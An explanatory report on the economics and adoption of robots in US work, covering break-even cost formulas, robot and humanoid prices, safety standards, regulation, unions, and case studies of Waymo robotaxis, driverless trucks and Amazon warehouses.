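Playground expects the best system to finish nine in ten of the hardest tasks on a leading real-robot benchmark by late 2027 if the pace since September holds. That would be a major advance, but each task would still take minutes, and the forecast projects a year ahead from only three months of progress.

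Better evidence of a break would come from workplaces. If one model could load dishwashers in hundreds of kitchens it had never seen, at roughly a person's speed and for weeks without an engineer's help, the old 2% rate would be a poor guide to the future. In Anthropic's index, such a change would first raise the share of hours that robots can do in open settings, now 1%. An increase to 5% would matter more than a four-point rise in the 34%, because robots could then do that work in the places where people do it now.

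## When a robot costs less than a worker

Robots can do about a third of US work by hours, but Anthropic finds them cost-competitive for only 0.3% of job tasks. The machine's price is part of the reason, but employers also pay to install, program, repair and supervise the robot. A robot that is slow or often idle spreads these costs over little work.

### The break-even formula

A robot breaks even when a year of its work costs no more than paying people to produce the same amount:

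(P + I) / L + M + E + S ≤ q × W

P is the purchase price, I is the cost of installation and programming, and L is the number of years the robot stays in use. M, E and S are the yearly costs of maintenance, energy and supervision. W is the yearly cost of one worker, including benefits, which make up about 30% of what private US employers spend on labor. The last term, q, is the robot's output as a multiple of one worker's:

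q = (robot's hours / worker's hours) × (robot's speed / worker's speed)

A robot that works twice as many hours as a worker at half the speed has a q of 1. The formula ignores interest, which would make the robot somewhat more expensive because most of its cost comes at the start.

Suppose a robot arm costs $60,000, plus $90,000 to install and program, and lasts six years. Each daily shift it works adds yearly costs of $6,000 for maintenance, $500 for electricity, and $10,000 for an eighth of the time of a technician who costs $80,000 a year. The robot works at 60% of the speed of a human worker, who costs $50,000 a year.

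| Yearly cost | One shift | Two shifts | Three shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase and installation | $25,000 | $25,000 | $25,000 |
| Maintenance | $6,000 | $12,000 | $18,000 |
| Energy | $500 | $1,000 | $1,500 |
| Supervision | $10,000 | $20,000 | $30,000 |
| Total | $41,500 | $58,000 | $74,500 |
| Output, in workers (q) | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| Cost of one worker's output | $69,200 | $48,300 | $41,400 |

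On one shift, the robot costs $69,200 for work that a person would do for $50,000. It is slightly cheaper than people on two shifts and clearly cheaper on three. Even if running around the clock wore out the arm in three years instead of six, one worker's output would still cost about $47,000. A parcel hub might have enough work for three shifts, but most restaurants and repair shops don't.

Lowering the purchase price saves less than making the arm faster. Even with a free arm, producing one worker's output on a single shift would cost $52,500. Free installation would bring that down to $44,200, and an arm as fast as a person would bring it down to $41,500 at the original prices. A faster arm does more work, so the employer can spread every other cost over more output.

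An employer might still decline to buy a robot that passes this test. In the two-shift case, the robot each year replaces $60,000 of labor and costs $33,000 to run, so the employer would need about five and a half years to recover the initial $150,000. Manufacturers often want equipment to pay for itself within two or three years, partly because they can't be sure they will still be making the same product after that.

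### Anthropic's cost estimates

Anthropic made this comparison for the whole US economy. According to 中村, its researchers added up the costs of a robot's purchase, installation, maintenance, electricity and human supervision, and compared the yearly total with the cost of people doing the same amount of work. They had Claude estimate these costs too, using published material rather than workplace measurements.

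Packing is one of the few occupations where a robot costs less than a worker. The study estimates that packing costs about $45,400 a year by robot and $49,000 by hand. That $3,600 saving would disappear if the robot cost 8% more than Claude estimated. For dishwashing, the study estimates that a robot costs more than three times as much as a worker. That estimate is plausible because the job pays little and many kitchens need a dishwasher for only part of the day.

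The cost of a robot depends heavily on whether it has to do one task or a whole job. 최 reports that automating everything a welder does, including moving large parts and climbing ladders, would cost about five times as much as employing the welder. An employer could buy a robot for the welding alone, but would still need someone for the rest, and the robot would stand idle while that person got the next part into position.

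The 0.3% appears to be a share of working time, and 中村 reads it that way. If so, robots are cheaper than people for slightly less than 1% of the work they can do. The 0.3% would equal the working hours of roughly half a million Americans, though those hours may be spread across many more people's jobs.

The figure is probably low partly because the study looks at work people still do. Where robots have been clearly cheaper for years, as in spot-welding car bodies, employers have mostly bought them already, and people now spend few hours on the task. The share of human work that a robot could do more cheaply will therefore tend to be small at any given time, even if robots are useful to industry, because it includes only the opportunities that employers haven't yet taken.

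The 0.3% share is sensitive, in relative terms, to robot costs. 최 reports that if robot prices fell by another 20%, the share would rise to 0.8% of working hours. Likewise, if Claude's cost estimates are a quarter too high, the true share is already about 0.8%, nearly three times the published figure. That is still below 1%, so the conclusion that robots are too expensive for most of what they can do would hold even with fairly large errors in the estimates.

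### The same gap in computer vision

Researchers had already found a similar gap in software. In *Beyond AI Exposure* (2024), Maja Svanberg and colleagues asked which tasks that rely on sight would be worth automating with computer vision. They surveyed people familiar with the tasks about how accurate a system would have to be, estimated the cost of building and running such a system, and compared that cost with the wages employers pay for the tasks. Only 23% of those wages went to work that would be cheaper to automate. Penn Wharton later applied this figure to language models.

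One example is a small bakery with five bakers who each earn $48,000 a year and spend about 6% of their time checking ingredients by eye, for instance for spoilage. A camera system could do this, but it would save at most 5 × $48,000 × 0.06, or about $14,000 a year, much less than it would cost to develop and maintain. The bakery also couldn't dismiss anyone, because it would still need each baker for the other 94% of their work.

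Once a computer vision system exists, another copy costs very little, so a large chain could use it in hundreds of bakeries, or a software company could sell it to thousands of small ones. 中村 points out that robots lack this advantage because someone has to build, install and maintain each one. Every bakery would need its own robot arm, which would still be idle 94% of the time. This may partly explain why the cost-competitive share is 23% for computer vision and under 1% for robots, although the first is a share of wages, the second is a share of hours, and the two studies estimated costs differently.

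### The cost of installation

A rule of thumb in the industry is that a finished robot system costs about three times as much as the robot itself. The rest pays for grippers shaped for the product, clamps or conveyors that hold parts in place, safety fences or sensors, and weeks of an engineer's time. In *The Puzzle of the Missing Robots* (2022), Suzanne Berger and Benjamin Armstrong of MIT describe integration, the work of fitting a robot into an existing production process, as a large part of the reason small and medium-sized American manufacturers own so few robots. These companies tend to make many different products in small quantities, and they may have to pay for some of the integration again each time they change products.

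Say a robot saves $2 of labor on every part, and an engineer charges $5,000 to set it up for each new type of part. The company needs an order of at least 2,500 parts to recover the setup cost. A car plant makes that many of one part in a few days, but a small machine shop might never get such an order. If an employee could set up the robot by telling it what to do, and this took $100 of working time, an order of 50 parts would be enough.

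Robot foundation models might make this possible, and the saving could matter more to small companies than a cheaper robot would. Some of the engineering is already getting faster, as Anthropic's test with the robot dog showed. A robot that can find a part by looking for it needs fewer clamps. It could also do several jobs in the same place, such as washing dishes after lunch and mopping the floor at night, so it would work more hours. If an order fell through, the company could move the robot to another task or sell it, whereas custom fixtures are usually worth little to anyone else.

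But general robots currently give up speed to gain this flexibility, so both I and q fall in the formula. Even with no installation costs, the arm in the example would have to work at 53% of a person's speed to break even on one shift, and the language models that controlled robots in this autumn's benchmarks were often far slower than that. Some installation costs would also remain, because a robot strong enough to do heavy work can injure people, and a company has to assess the risks at each site whatever software the robot runs. A specialized machine will probably stay cheaper than any general robot for a product that a plant makes by the million.

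### What humanoid robots cost

Humanoids are the main attempt to build one robot for many jobs, and their prices vary widely. RethinkX, a think tank that forecasts rapid technological disruption, reports in *How much will robots cost in the future?* (2026) that the cheapest full-size models sold for well under $20,000 in June 2026. Makers of more capable machines for homes and general use were aiming for $20,000 to $30,000, and high-end industrial models still cost hundreds of thousands.

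McKinsey puts the current cost of a humanoid at $150,000 to $500,000 and thinks it must fall to between $20,000 and $50,000 before humanoids can compete widely with human labor. The required fall is between threefold (from $150,000 to $50,000) and 25-fold (from $500,000 to $20,000). The cheapest models have already reached the target range, but they are not the kind of robot McKinsey means. A factory needs a humanoid that can lift boxes all day without falling over or breaking down, and the stronger motors, better hands and longer-lasting joints this requires add to the cost.

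Humanoid robot prices seem to be falling fast. According to Live in the Future, the market research firm IDTechEx puts the average selling price at $114,700 in 2024 and expects it to be $37,000 by 2030, a decline of about 17% a year, though most of that decline is still a forecast. RethinkX also reports a steep fall in one leading manufacturer's average price, which was roughly $85,000 in 2023. These averages can mislead because they fall when a company starts selling a smaller, simpler model, even if the price of its industrial robot stays the same.

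Forecasts of very cheap robot labor come from spreading a low purchase price over many hours of work. *How quickly could robots scale up?*, from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, calculates that a $10,000 robot working nonstop for three years would cost $0.40 an hour in hardware. A $2,000 robot working the same hours would cost $0.08 an hour.

The arithmetic behind the $0.40 an hour is correct, but it covers only hardware, which could easily become the smallest part of the total cost. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that maintenance would be extra and offers cars as a guide, since their upkeep can easily reach 10% of their price each year. But a car driven 20 hours a day for three years would cover about a million miles, more than 20 times the usual distance. If a robot's upkeep rose in line with its use, maintenance would cost more than twice the robot's price every year. For the $10,000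 robot, that is about $3 an hour, or more than seven times the hardware cost. This is an extreme assumption, and $3 an hour would still be very cheap labor.

In *Does a robot cost $2 or $35 an hour?*, Minevich (2026) writes that a market worth trillions of dollars depends on the answer. The same machine can cost either amount. The table shows a hypothetical $30,000 humanoid that lasts three years and needs $3,000 of maintenance a year. In the favorable case, it works 8,000 hours a year at a person's speed, with no setup or supervision. In the unfavorable case, it works 2,000 hours a year at half that speed, costs another $30,000 to set up, and shares a $36-an-hour supervisor with five other robots.

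| Cost per hour | Favorable case | Unfavorable case |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase | $1.25 | $5.00 |
| Setup | $0 | $5.00 |
| Maintenance | $0.38 | $1.50 |
| Energy | $0.10 | $0.10 |
| Supervision | $0 | $6.00 |
| Total per hour of running | $1.73 | $17.60 |
| Total per hour of human work replaced | $1.73 | $35.20 |

A packer who costs $49,000 a year costs about $24 an hour, so the robot saves money in one case and loses it in the other. On current evidence, the first robots in ordinary workplaces will be closer to the unfavorable case, because they are slow and someone has to step in when they fail. If suppliers charged for each hour of finished work instead of selling the robot, employers would avoid much of this uncertainty, but suppliers would bear the cost of slow or idle robots.

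A robot's cost advantage also depends on which worker it is compared with. Live in the Future compares a robot costing $5.11 an hour with the average private-sector worker, who costs $48.27. That average is twice the cost of a packer and includes lawyers and software developers, whose work humanoids won't take over soon.

### How fast the gap could close

Anthropic's forecast that the cost-competitive share will take 40 years to reach 10% assumes that robot prices keep falling at their past rate, which 최 puts at about 3% a year. Spot-welding robot systems had a similar rate of decline, about 3.4% a year, based on the Boston Consulting Group's 2015 estimate that one cost $182,000 in 2005 and $133,000 in 2014.

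If a robot's whole yearly cost falls at a steady rate and wages stay fixed, the time to break-even is:

years = ln(robot's cost / worker's cost) / −ln(1 − yearly decline)

| Robot's cost today, relative to the worker's | 3% decline a year | 10% a year | 20% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times | 7 years | 2 years | 1 year |
| 3 times (about the level for dishwashing) | 36 years | 10 years | 5 years |
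| 5 times (a welder's whole job) | 53 years | 15 years | 7 years |

By the same formula, a price decline of 3% a year makes robots about 70% cheaper after 40 years, the point at which the share is forecast to reach 10%. Some of the tasks in that 10% therefore now cost up to 3.4 times as much by robot as by hand. The other 24 points of the 34% that robots can do cost more than 3.4 times as much. The share would also rise faster in later years. The first 20% fall in price takes about seven years and adds half a percentage point, while the following 33 years add more than nine points, or about four times as much per year.

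The forecast depends heavily on the 3% yearly decline in robot prices. If prices fell 10% a year, robots would be 70% cheaper in about 12 years. If they fell 17% a year, as IDTechEx projects for humanoids, that would take six and a half years, and the share would reach 10% around 2033 instead of 2066.

One argument for a faster decline is that costs tend to fall as a manufacturer makes more units, rather than as time passes. 80,000 Hours assumes that costs drop by 20% each time production doubles, a middle value between the 5% and 40% seen in other industries. At that rate, a thousandfold increase in production, or ten doublings, would cut the cost of a humanoid from about $100,000 to about $10,000. The cost might eventually fall further, because a humanoid contains only about a tenth as much material as a car. Under the same assumption, costs fall 3% a year if production doubles about every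 seven years, and 20% a year if it doubles every year. If humanoid production grows quickly, past price declines in a slowly growing industry will therefore be a poor guide to future prices.

The reasoning is sound, but the result depends heavily on the assumed rate. The same thousandfold increase would leave the price at about $60,000 if costs fell by 5% per doubling, and at about $600 if they fell by 40%. Nobody has made enough humanoids to know the true rate. The hands may be the hardest part to make cheaply, and 80,000 Hours doubles its lowest price estimate to allow for the components needed for fine movements.

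A more serious problem is that a robot's other costs don't fall as fast as its hardware costs, because the pay of installers, repair technicians and supervisors usually rises. Suppose a worker costs $50,000 a year and a robot doing the same task costs $150,000. If $30,000 of the robot's cost is labor that never gets cheaper, the other $120,000 has to fall to $20,000 for the robot to break even. That takes 59 years at a 3% annual decline and 17 years at 10%, compared with 36 and 10 years if the robot's whole cost fell at those rates. If the labor costs more than $50,000, the robot will always cost more than the worker, even if the hardware is free.

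Rising wages could bring the date forward. The study holds wages and the content of jobs fixed, as 中村 notes, but the cost of employing people normally rises. Live in the Future projects that the average private-sector worker's hourly cost will rise from $48.27 to $57.10 by 2031, or about 3.4% a year. If wages rose at that rate and robots became 3% cheaper each year, a robot that now costs three times as much as a worker would break even in 17 years instead of 36. But much of that wage growth is inflation, which would also raise the price of robots. If wages grew 1% a year faster than inflation and robots became 3% cheaper a year after inflation, the robot would break even in 27 years.

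The largest omission from a forecast based on prices alone is improvement in the robots themselves. A robot that works twice as fast does the same job in half the time, so each unit of output costs about half as much. If prices fell 3% a year, it would take 23 years to save that much. Better software can also make an existing robot faster and reduce the number of failures that need a supervisor's attention. The researchers recognized that mass production and more capable robots could narrow the gap, and according to 中村, they also ran scenarios in which progress speeds up.

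Forty years is therefore probably too long. The 3% annual fall in cost comes from an industry that sold factories machines with fixed routines, and it leaves out the gains in speed and reliability that robot models are starting to make. But the 17% annual fall projected for humanoids is probably too fast for the total cost, because it covers only the purchase price. If the cost of a given amount of robot work fell by 5 to 10% a year, robots would become cost-competitive for 10% of job tasks in about 12 to 24 years. That range is a guess, since there is no good public record of what robots with the new AI models cost per unit of finished work. The best source would be contracts that pay for each parcel sorted or pallet unloaded, because their prices would include setup, breakdowns and the people who step in to help.

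## What else has to change: workplaces, rules, customers and supply

A company may leave a job to people even when a robot could do it well for less money. Its building may not suit robots, the law may forbid them, its customers may prefer a person, or the manufacturer may have none to deliver. Anthropic lists regulations and preferences among the barriers to automation besides price. Companies have made the most progress on these obstacles in driving and warehousing.

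### How many robots are working now

US companies installed almost 38,500 industrial robots in 2025, 12% more than the year before, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. The United States was the second-largest market, though China installed about nine times as many. US factories have roughly 400,000 industrial robots, or about three for every 100 manufacturing workers. Many of these are arms that repeat a fixed routine and sense too little to count as robots in Anthropic's index.

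Estimates of humanoid robot shipments vary widely. The market research firm IDC counted close to 25,000 worldwide in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025 (Sellers, 2026, *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs*). *Humanoid robot shipments top 22,000 in 1H26 as industrial use gains ground* (Yu, 2026) gives a slightly lower total of more than 22,000. Another firm, Smart Analytics Global, counted about 19,100 (TechRepublic, 2026, *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share*), but a Chinese industry report put shipments from China alone at more than 40,000 (Tao and Zhang, 2026, *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units*).

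The two research firms disagree even more about what the robots do. According to IT之家's *今年上半年全球人形机器人出货近2.5万台同比增长432.1%，中国独占1.9万台* (2026), IDC found that 69% of the robots went to research and education, performances and displays, and government centers that collect training data. The other 31% went to all other uses, up from 16% in 2025. Smart Analytics Global puts industrial and commercial uses at more than 70%. The firms probably classify borderline cases differently, since a robot that greets visitors in a showroom could count as commercial or as a display. Even IDC's 31% somewhat overstates paid work, because it includes small companion robots for homes.

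These figures suggest that between 7,700 and 13,400 humanoids entered something like ordinary use worldwide in six months. Most are in China. Smart Analytics Global attributes over 85% of demand to Chinese customers, which leaves fewer than 3,000 humanoids of any kind for the rest of the world. IDC's figures leave about 5,500. Either way, humanoids do too little work in the United States to affect any national employment statistic.

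### Fitting robots into workplaces and jobs

About 23 of the 34 percentage points in Anthropic's robot estimate depend on purpose-built workplaces. Rebuilding a site stops work there, so companies tend to wait until they are opening a new building or replacing a production line anyway. A company that rents its space may also need the landlord's permission, and a plumbing company doesn't control the buildings its plumbers work in.

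Humanoid makers want to avoid the rebuilding. BMW used robots from the startup Figure AI for 11 months at its plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, where they loaded more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts, or roughly 400 per working day. According to Sellers, the head of BMW's production network said the trial showed that a humanoid could work in an existing car factory. But the robots did a single task at a station already arranged for automation, where conventional robots welded the parts afterward, so the trial is weak evidence that humanoids can work in the rest of the plant.

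Even where a robot fits in, the employer can cut a position only if the robot takes over enough of the work. If the remaining tasks can be shared out freely, the number of positions that could go is roughly:

positions = number of workers × share of their time saved, rounded down

A robot that saves 15% of each person's time frees no position in a team of five (0.75, rounded down) but seven in a team of 50. Large sites therefore have more to gain from partial automation than small ones. This calculation is optimistic, because the remaining tasks often have to happen at the same time or in different places. A clerk who stocks shelves between customers has to be in the shop even if a robot does the stocking.

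### Safety beside people

The usual way to protect people from an industrial robot is to keep them away from it. A fence blocks access, or a laser scanner stops the arm when someone comes close. The alternative is to limit how hard the robot can hit a person. The international standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, has covered this approach in detail since its 2025 revision. The limits restrict weight and speed, because the energy of a moving robot is:

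energy = ½ × mass × speed²

A robot arm moving at half speed has a quarter of the kinetic energy, but each movement may take twice as long. A robot safe enough to work beside people can therefore be too slow to pay for itself.

OSHA, the federal workplace safety regulator, has no standard specifically for robots. It applies general rules on guarding machinery, and employers rely on voluntary standards for the details.

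Safety standards for robot arms don't solve the problem of humanoids falling over. An emergency stop cuts power to an arm and brakes hold it in place, but a two-legged robot falls over without power. A 70-kilogram humanoid walking at one meter per second has 35 joules of kinetic energy. If it collapses and its center of mass drops 80 centimeters, the fall releases about 550 joules, nearly 16 times as much. In 2025 an ISO working group began drafting a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for robots that need constant control to stay upright. Until manufacturers can show that their humanoids are safe around people, most will have to work in closed-off areas, where a cheaper wheeled machine could often do the job.

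### Liability and unions

A US worker injured by a robot usually can't sue the employer, because workers' compensation replaces the lawsuit, but can sue the company that made or installed the robot. Investigators can usually find out why a robot moved as it did if it follows a fixed program, but this is harder if a large model chose the movement. The manufacturer, the model's developer and the employer may then each blame the others. Insurers also have few past claims to base prices on.

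Damages for accidents can be large. In August 2025 a Florida jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million over a fatal crash involving its Autopilot driver-assistance system, although the jury assigned most of the blame to the driver. A company that supplies thousands of identical robots might face many such claims over a single fault.

Unions can delay robots where they have enough members. Dockworkers on the East and Gulf coasts went on strike in October 2024, and the contract that followed bars fully automated port equipment until 2030. Las Vegas hotel workers instead won severance pay of $2,000 for each year of service if technology eliminates their jobs. Replacing someone with ten years of service would therefore cost an extra $20,000, which might delay a purchase but would rarely prevent it. Only about 6% of US private-sector workers belong to a union, so most employers face neither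 obstacle.

Unions can also seek protection through legislation. In 2023 and 2024, California lawmakers passed Teamsters-backed bills to require a person aboard heavy driverless trucks, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed both.

### Customers who want a person

Surveys suggest more distrust of robots than people's behavior does. In early 2025, only 13% of US drivers told the motoring organization AAA that they would trust a self-driving car to carry them, and about 60% said they were afraid to ride in one. But that spring in San Francisco, passengers were paying extra to ride without a driver. The price-comparison company Obi found an average fare of about $20 with Waymo, compared with $14 to $16 with Lyft and Uber.

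Some of these passengers may have been tourists trying something new, and San Francisco residents may be unusually fond of technology. Still, the survey would have been a poor forecast of demand. Resistance is likely to last longer where customers are partly paying for contact with a person. A hospital patient might accept a robot that delivers clean sheets but object to one that helps with bathing. In warehousing and manufacturing, customers rarely see who did the work.

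### Building enough robots

One percent of US work is the work of roughly 1.6 million people. In the cost example earlier, a robot running two shifts at 60% of human speed did the work of 1.2 people, so replacing 1.6 million people would take about 1.3 million such robots. Installing them at the 2025 rate would take 35 years, even if none wore out. This is only a rough guide, since a fast machine on a production line can do the work of several people.

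Humanoid production could grow much faster, but forecasts are unstable. IDC (2026) expected shipments of more than 510,000 in 2030, then raised its forecast to over 750,000 within months. Even if all 750,000 went to the United States and each did the work of 1.2 people, they would cover less than 0.6% of US work. Elon Musk told investors in October 2026 that Tesla would need at least a year to reach 20,000 Optimus humanoids a week, or about a million a year, which is more than IDC expects from the whole industry in 2030. Musk predicted in 2019 that Tesla would have a million robotaxis on the road the next year, and it did not, so this target deserves little weight.

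US policy has tightened the supply of robots. On July 28, 2026, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which must approve wireless devices before companies can sell them, stopped authorizing new foreign-made "advanced robotic devices." IDC's *What Does the US Robotics Ban on Foreign Imports Really Mean?* (2026) explains that the rule covers most wireless ground robots over about 4.4 pounds, including robot vacuums, but exempts road vehicles and fixed industrial arms. ABC News' *US bans foreign-made humanoid robots, targeting China over national security* (2026) presents it more narrowly, as a ban on humanoids. Companies can keep selling models that are already approved, and can apply for conditional approval of new ones if they move production to the United States.

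In IDC's worst case, the rule stays in force through 2030, and US shipments that year would be 58% below its normal forecast for humanoids and 43% below for professional and commercial robots. American manufacturers can't easily fill the gap, because they buy motors, batteries and rare earth materials from China, and IDC doesn't expect them to reach mass production before the end of 2028. Industrial Info Resources' *U.S. Auto Industry Drives Robotics Demand, but Potential Grows* counts more than $20 billion of active and proposed US projects to make robots and related equipment, though companies may never build some of them.

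Electricity is a smaller obstacle. A million humanoids drawing 500 watts each around the clock would need 500 megawatts, about as much as one large data center. Repairs could be harder to arrange, because technicians have to be within reach of every site and a small business with one robot has no spare.

### Driving

Robotaxis have met more of these conditions than any other robots that work among the public. Alphabet's Waymo served five metropolitan areas by mid-2025. It served 14 cities in early September 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*) and 15 metropolitan areas by late October (Herger, 2026, *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold*).

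Bloomberg estimates that Waymo has more than 1,200 cars in the San Francisco area, 900 in Los Angeles and 500 in Phoenix, together about two thirds of its fleet (reproduced in Herger, 2026, *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*). The Los Angeles service covers about 120 square miles, equal to a quarter of the city's area. Waymo chooses and maps the streets it uses but doesn't have to rebuild them.

Waymo had about 4,000 cars in October 2026 and plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (DiMauro 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). It also has a target of 8,000 by the end of 2026 (Stumpf 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). Its fleet has roughly doubled each year since May 2025, when it had about 1,500 cars. At that rate, it would have about 9,000 by the end of 2027, and reaching 20,000 would require growing about fourfold a year. Waymo's new vans come from Zeekr,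 a Chinese carmaker, so the plan also depends on trade policy.

*Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars completed 1.53 million rides in California in September, or about 51,000 a day. Waymo had a little over 2,100 cars in the state, so each averaged roughly 24 rides a day. But the cars drove nearly half their miles without a passenger, for instance on the way to a pickup or a charger. The share was lower for human drivers. California regulators estimated that ride-hailing cars drove 39% of their miles empty in 2018.

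**Rules.** The federal government regulates how vehicles are built, and the states decide who or what may drive them. A car without a steering wheel needs a federal exemption, which has covered at most 2,500 vehicles a year per manufacturer. Waymo's cars have steering wheels, so this limit doesn't apply to them. California requires one permit to operate cars without a human driver and another to charge passengers. Texas long required very little, but in 2026 it began to require state authorization. In February 2026, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, withdrew a proposal to allow commercial robotaxis outside New York City. Taxi and ride-hailing drivers in Washington have protested against a similar plan there, according to the Emirati news site 24.

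Regulators can also withdraw permission. California suspended the permits of Cruise, a rival of Waymo, in October 2023 after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another car had hit. General Motors, which owned Cruise, stopped funding the company's robotaxi work a little over a year later.

**Safety record.** Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo compared 56.7 million of the company's driverless miles with human driving in the same cities and found that the driverless cars had 85% fewer crashes involving serious injury. That distance is too short to compare deaths. At the US rate of about 1.2 traffic deaths per 100 million miles, average drivers would have had fewer than one. The cars also make mistakes that few careful people would. In December 2025 Waymo recalled the software in more than 3,000 cars because some had driven past stopped school buses.

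**Remote staff.** Waymo told a US senator in early 2026 that about 70 remote assistants were on duty at any time for some 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43. They give the cars guidance in confusing situations but don't steer them. This takes little labor per ride, but there can be too few assistants when many cars need help at once. When a power failure darkened San Francisco's traffic lights in December 2025, many cars sent requests at the same time, and some blocked intersections while they waited.

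Other work has moved from drivers to depot workers. *Driverless taxis still need workers, and that may shape robotaxi economics* (Salvador, 2026) describes research finding that robotaxis spread work across other roles instead of removing people from the business. *Former Lyft Drivers Now Doing Menial Tasks for Their Waymo Overlords* (Landymore, 2026) reports that some former Lyft drivers now clean and service Waymo's cars. Nobody has published a full count of these jobs, so it is hard to say how many driving jobs they offset.

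**Effects on drivers.** Early signs suggest that human drivers are losing work. *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers* (Tidmarsh, 2026) cites data from Gridwise, which tracks gig workers' earnings, showing that ride-hailing drivers in Los Angeles have worked less and earned less overall since Waymo arrived. A union in Atlanta also blames Waymo for lower pay (Landymore, 2026, *Uber Drivers Say Waymo Robotaxis Are Driving Down Their Pay*). This is plausible, particularly in Atlanta, where passengers book Waymo's cars through Uber's app.

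But a comparison of earnings before and after Waymo's arrival can't separate its effect from changes in tourism, fares or the number of drivers. A comparison with similar cities that have no robotaxis would be more convincing.

**Trucks.** Driverless trucks are several years behind robotaxis. Aurora began hauling freight without a driver between Dallas and Houston in spring 2025. Within weeks it put an observer back in the driver's seat at the request of Paccar, the truck's manufacturer. By January 2026 its trucks had covered 250,000 driverless miles, and it aimed to have more than 200 driverless trucks by the end of the year, compared with about two million heavy truck drivers in the United States.

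Long highway routes suit driverless trucks well. Federal rules allow a truck driver 11 hours of driving before a long rest, while a driverless truck can keep going until it needs fuel. But truckers also inspect loads, fasten cargo and back up to awkward loading docks. Aurora is automating the highway stretch between terminals and leaving many of the other tasks to people.

Some rules assume that there is a driver. Federal law requires truckers who stop on the roadside to put out warning triangles, which a driverless truck can't do. Aurora took well over a year to get around this rule. The regulator refused it an exemption in 2024, then in October 2025 temporarily allowed it to use flashing beacons on the cab instead.

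### Warehouses

Amazon had an easier start than Waymo because it controls its own buildings, needs no state permit to run robots indoors, and has few US warehouse workers under union contract. It bought the robot maker Kiva Systems in 2012 and put its millionth robot into service in July 2025. Many of these robots are low, wheeled machines that carry shelves of goods to workers across floor areas closed to people. Amazon solved the safety problem largely by keeping people away from the robots, and the workplace problem by designing the building around the machines.

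In October 2025 the New York Times reported on internal documents from Amazon's robotics team. The team expected automation to eliminate the need for more than 160,000 US hires by 2027, and more than 600,000 by 2033, while the company sold twice as many products. Its long-term goal was to automate 75% of operations. Amazon replied that the documents were incomplete and did not represent its overall hiring strategy, and pointed out that it was about to hire 250,000 people for the holiday season.

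The reply doesn't contradict the report, because a company can hire many seasonal workers and still need fewer permanent ones than it otherwise would. But the robotics team might have exaggerated its usefulness, and the documents describe hires that Amazon would avoid rather than layoffs.

Amazon's warehouse in Shreveport, Louisiana, has about 1,000 robots and, according to the same documents, needed about a quarter fewer workers than it would have without them. Amazon planned to copy the design at about 40 sites by the end of 2027. People are still needed because the robots can't handle everything. Amazon estimated in 2025 that Vulcan, a robotic arm with a sense of touch, could handle about 75% of the kinds of items the company stocks. If the rest arrive in no particular order, someone has to be at hand throughout the shift.

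Humanoids have made much less progress. Sellers reports that Digit, a two-legged robot made by Agility Robotics, has moved more than 100,000 plastic totes at a Georgia warehouse run by the logistics company GXO. The Chinese parcel robot described earlier could handle that many items in three and a half days, although its parcels arrive on a belt and Digit has to walk. At sites run by the manufacturer Schaeffler, Digit moved about 25,000 totes with roughly 98% accuracy. If every error needed a person, someone would have had to step in about 500 times.

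Trying Digit, Agility's humanoid robot, costs employers about $500,000, which rules out most small companies. Agility still has more than $300 million in multi-year orders from customers including Amazon and GXO, according to *Tesla and Amazon are building the workforce a 1921 play imagined* (Alexander, 2026). But the research firm Gartner predicts that fewer than 20 companies will have humanoids in regular production in manufacturing or supply chains through 2028. It expects wheeled, purpose-built robots to do better in busy warehouses for now.

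| Condition | Robotaxis | Driverless trucks | Amazon's warehouse robots | Humanoids in warehouses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable workplace | Yes, in mapped areas | On selected highways | In new and refitted buildings | In closed-off areas |
| Enough of the job covered | Driving, but not cleaning or charging | Highway driving only | Moving goods, but not all picking | Usually one task |
| Safety | Good record on injuries | Too few miles to judge | Mostly by keeping people apart | No finished standard in 2025 |
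| Law | Varies by state and city | Varies by state, with some federal obstacles | Few limits | No new foreign models without special approval |
| Customers | Willing to pay more in San Francisco | Rarely affected | Rarely affected | Rarely affected |
| Supply | Far short of plans | Very small fleets | Depends on how fast Amazon refits sites | Very small numbers |

The main limits on robotaxis are now the number of cars and the cities that still refuse them. Amazon's main limits are refitting its older buildings and handling awkward items.

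### How long adoption could take

Earlier machines took decades to spread. Electric motors supplied about 5% of the mechanical power in US factories in 1899 and did not pass half until around 1919. The economic historian Paul David explained the delay in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Factory owners first replaced the steam engine with one big motor and kept the old system of shafts and belts. The larger gains came when they built new factories with a motor on each machine, which let them arrange the machines in the order of the work.

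Telephone companies were slower still. AT&T took nearly a century to replace its operators with mechanical switches, a technology from the 1880s. James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross attribute this partly to how closely operators' work was connected to almost everything else the company did, from billing to the design of telephones. Industrial robots have also spread slowly. The first one went into use at a General Motors plant in 1961, as Alexander notes, and 65 years later people still far outnumber robots in US factories.

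AI could shorten the wait in several ways. The International Federation of Robotics reports that easier programming and integration are already lowering the cost of deployment and opening robots to new customers. Robots that can work in ordinary buildings don't require the kind of rebuilding that slowed the adoption of electric motors. Companies can also improve a whole fleet at once by sending out new software. Waymo could correct its school bus error in thousands of cars without retraining drivers, though a bad update could spread a fault to all of them just as easily.

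Investors have started to expect faster adoption. A Goldman Sachs banker says in Axios' *Goldman bankers say the next AI boom is in the physical economy* (2026) that manufacturers used to ask whether factories would adopt AI and now ask how quickly automation will spread. Goldman earns fees from financing such investments, so this is modest evidence.

AI does less to speed up the other conditions. Better software can't end a port contract before 2030. It may help engineers design a motor factory, but someone still has to build it. Regulators and insurers also want a record of safe operation, which takes time to collect however good the robot is.

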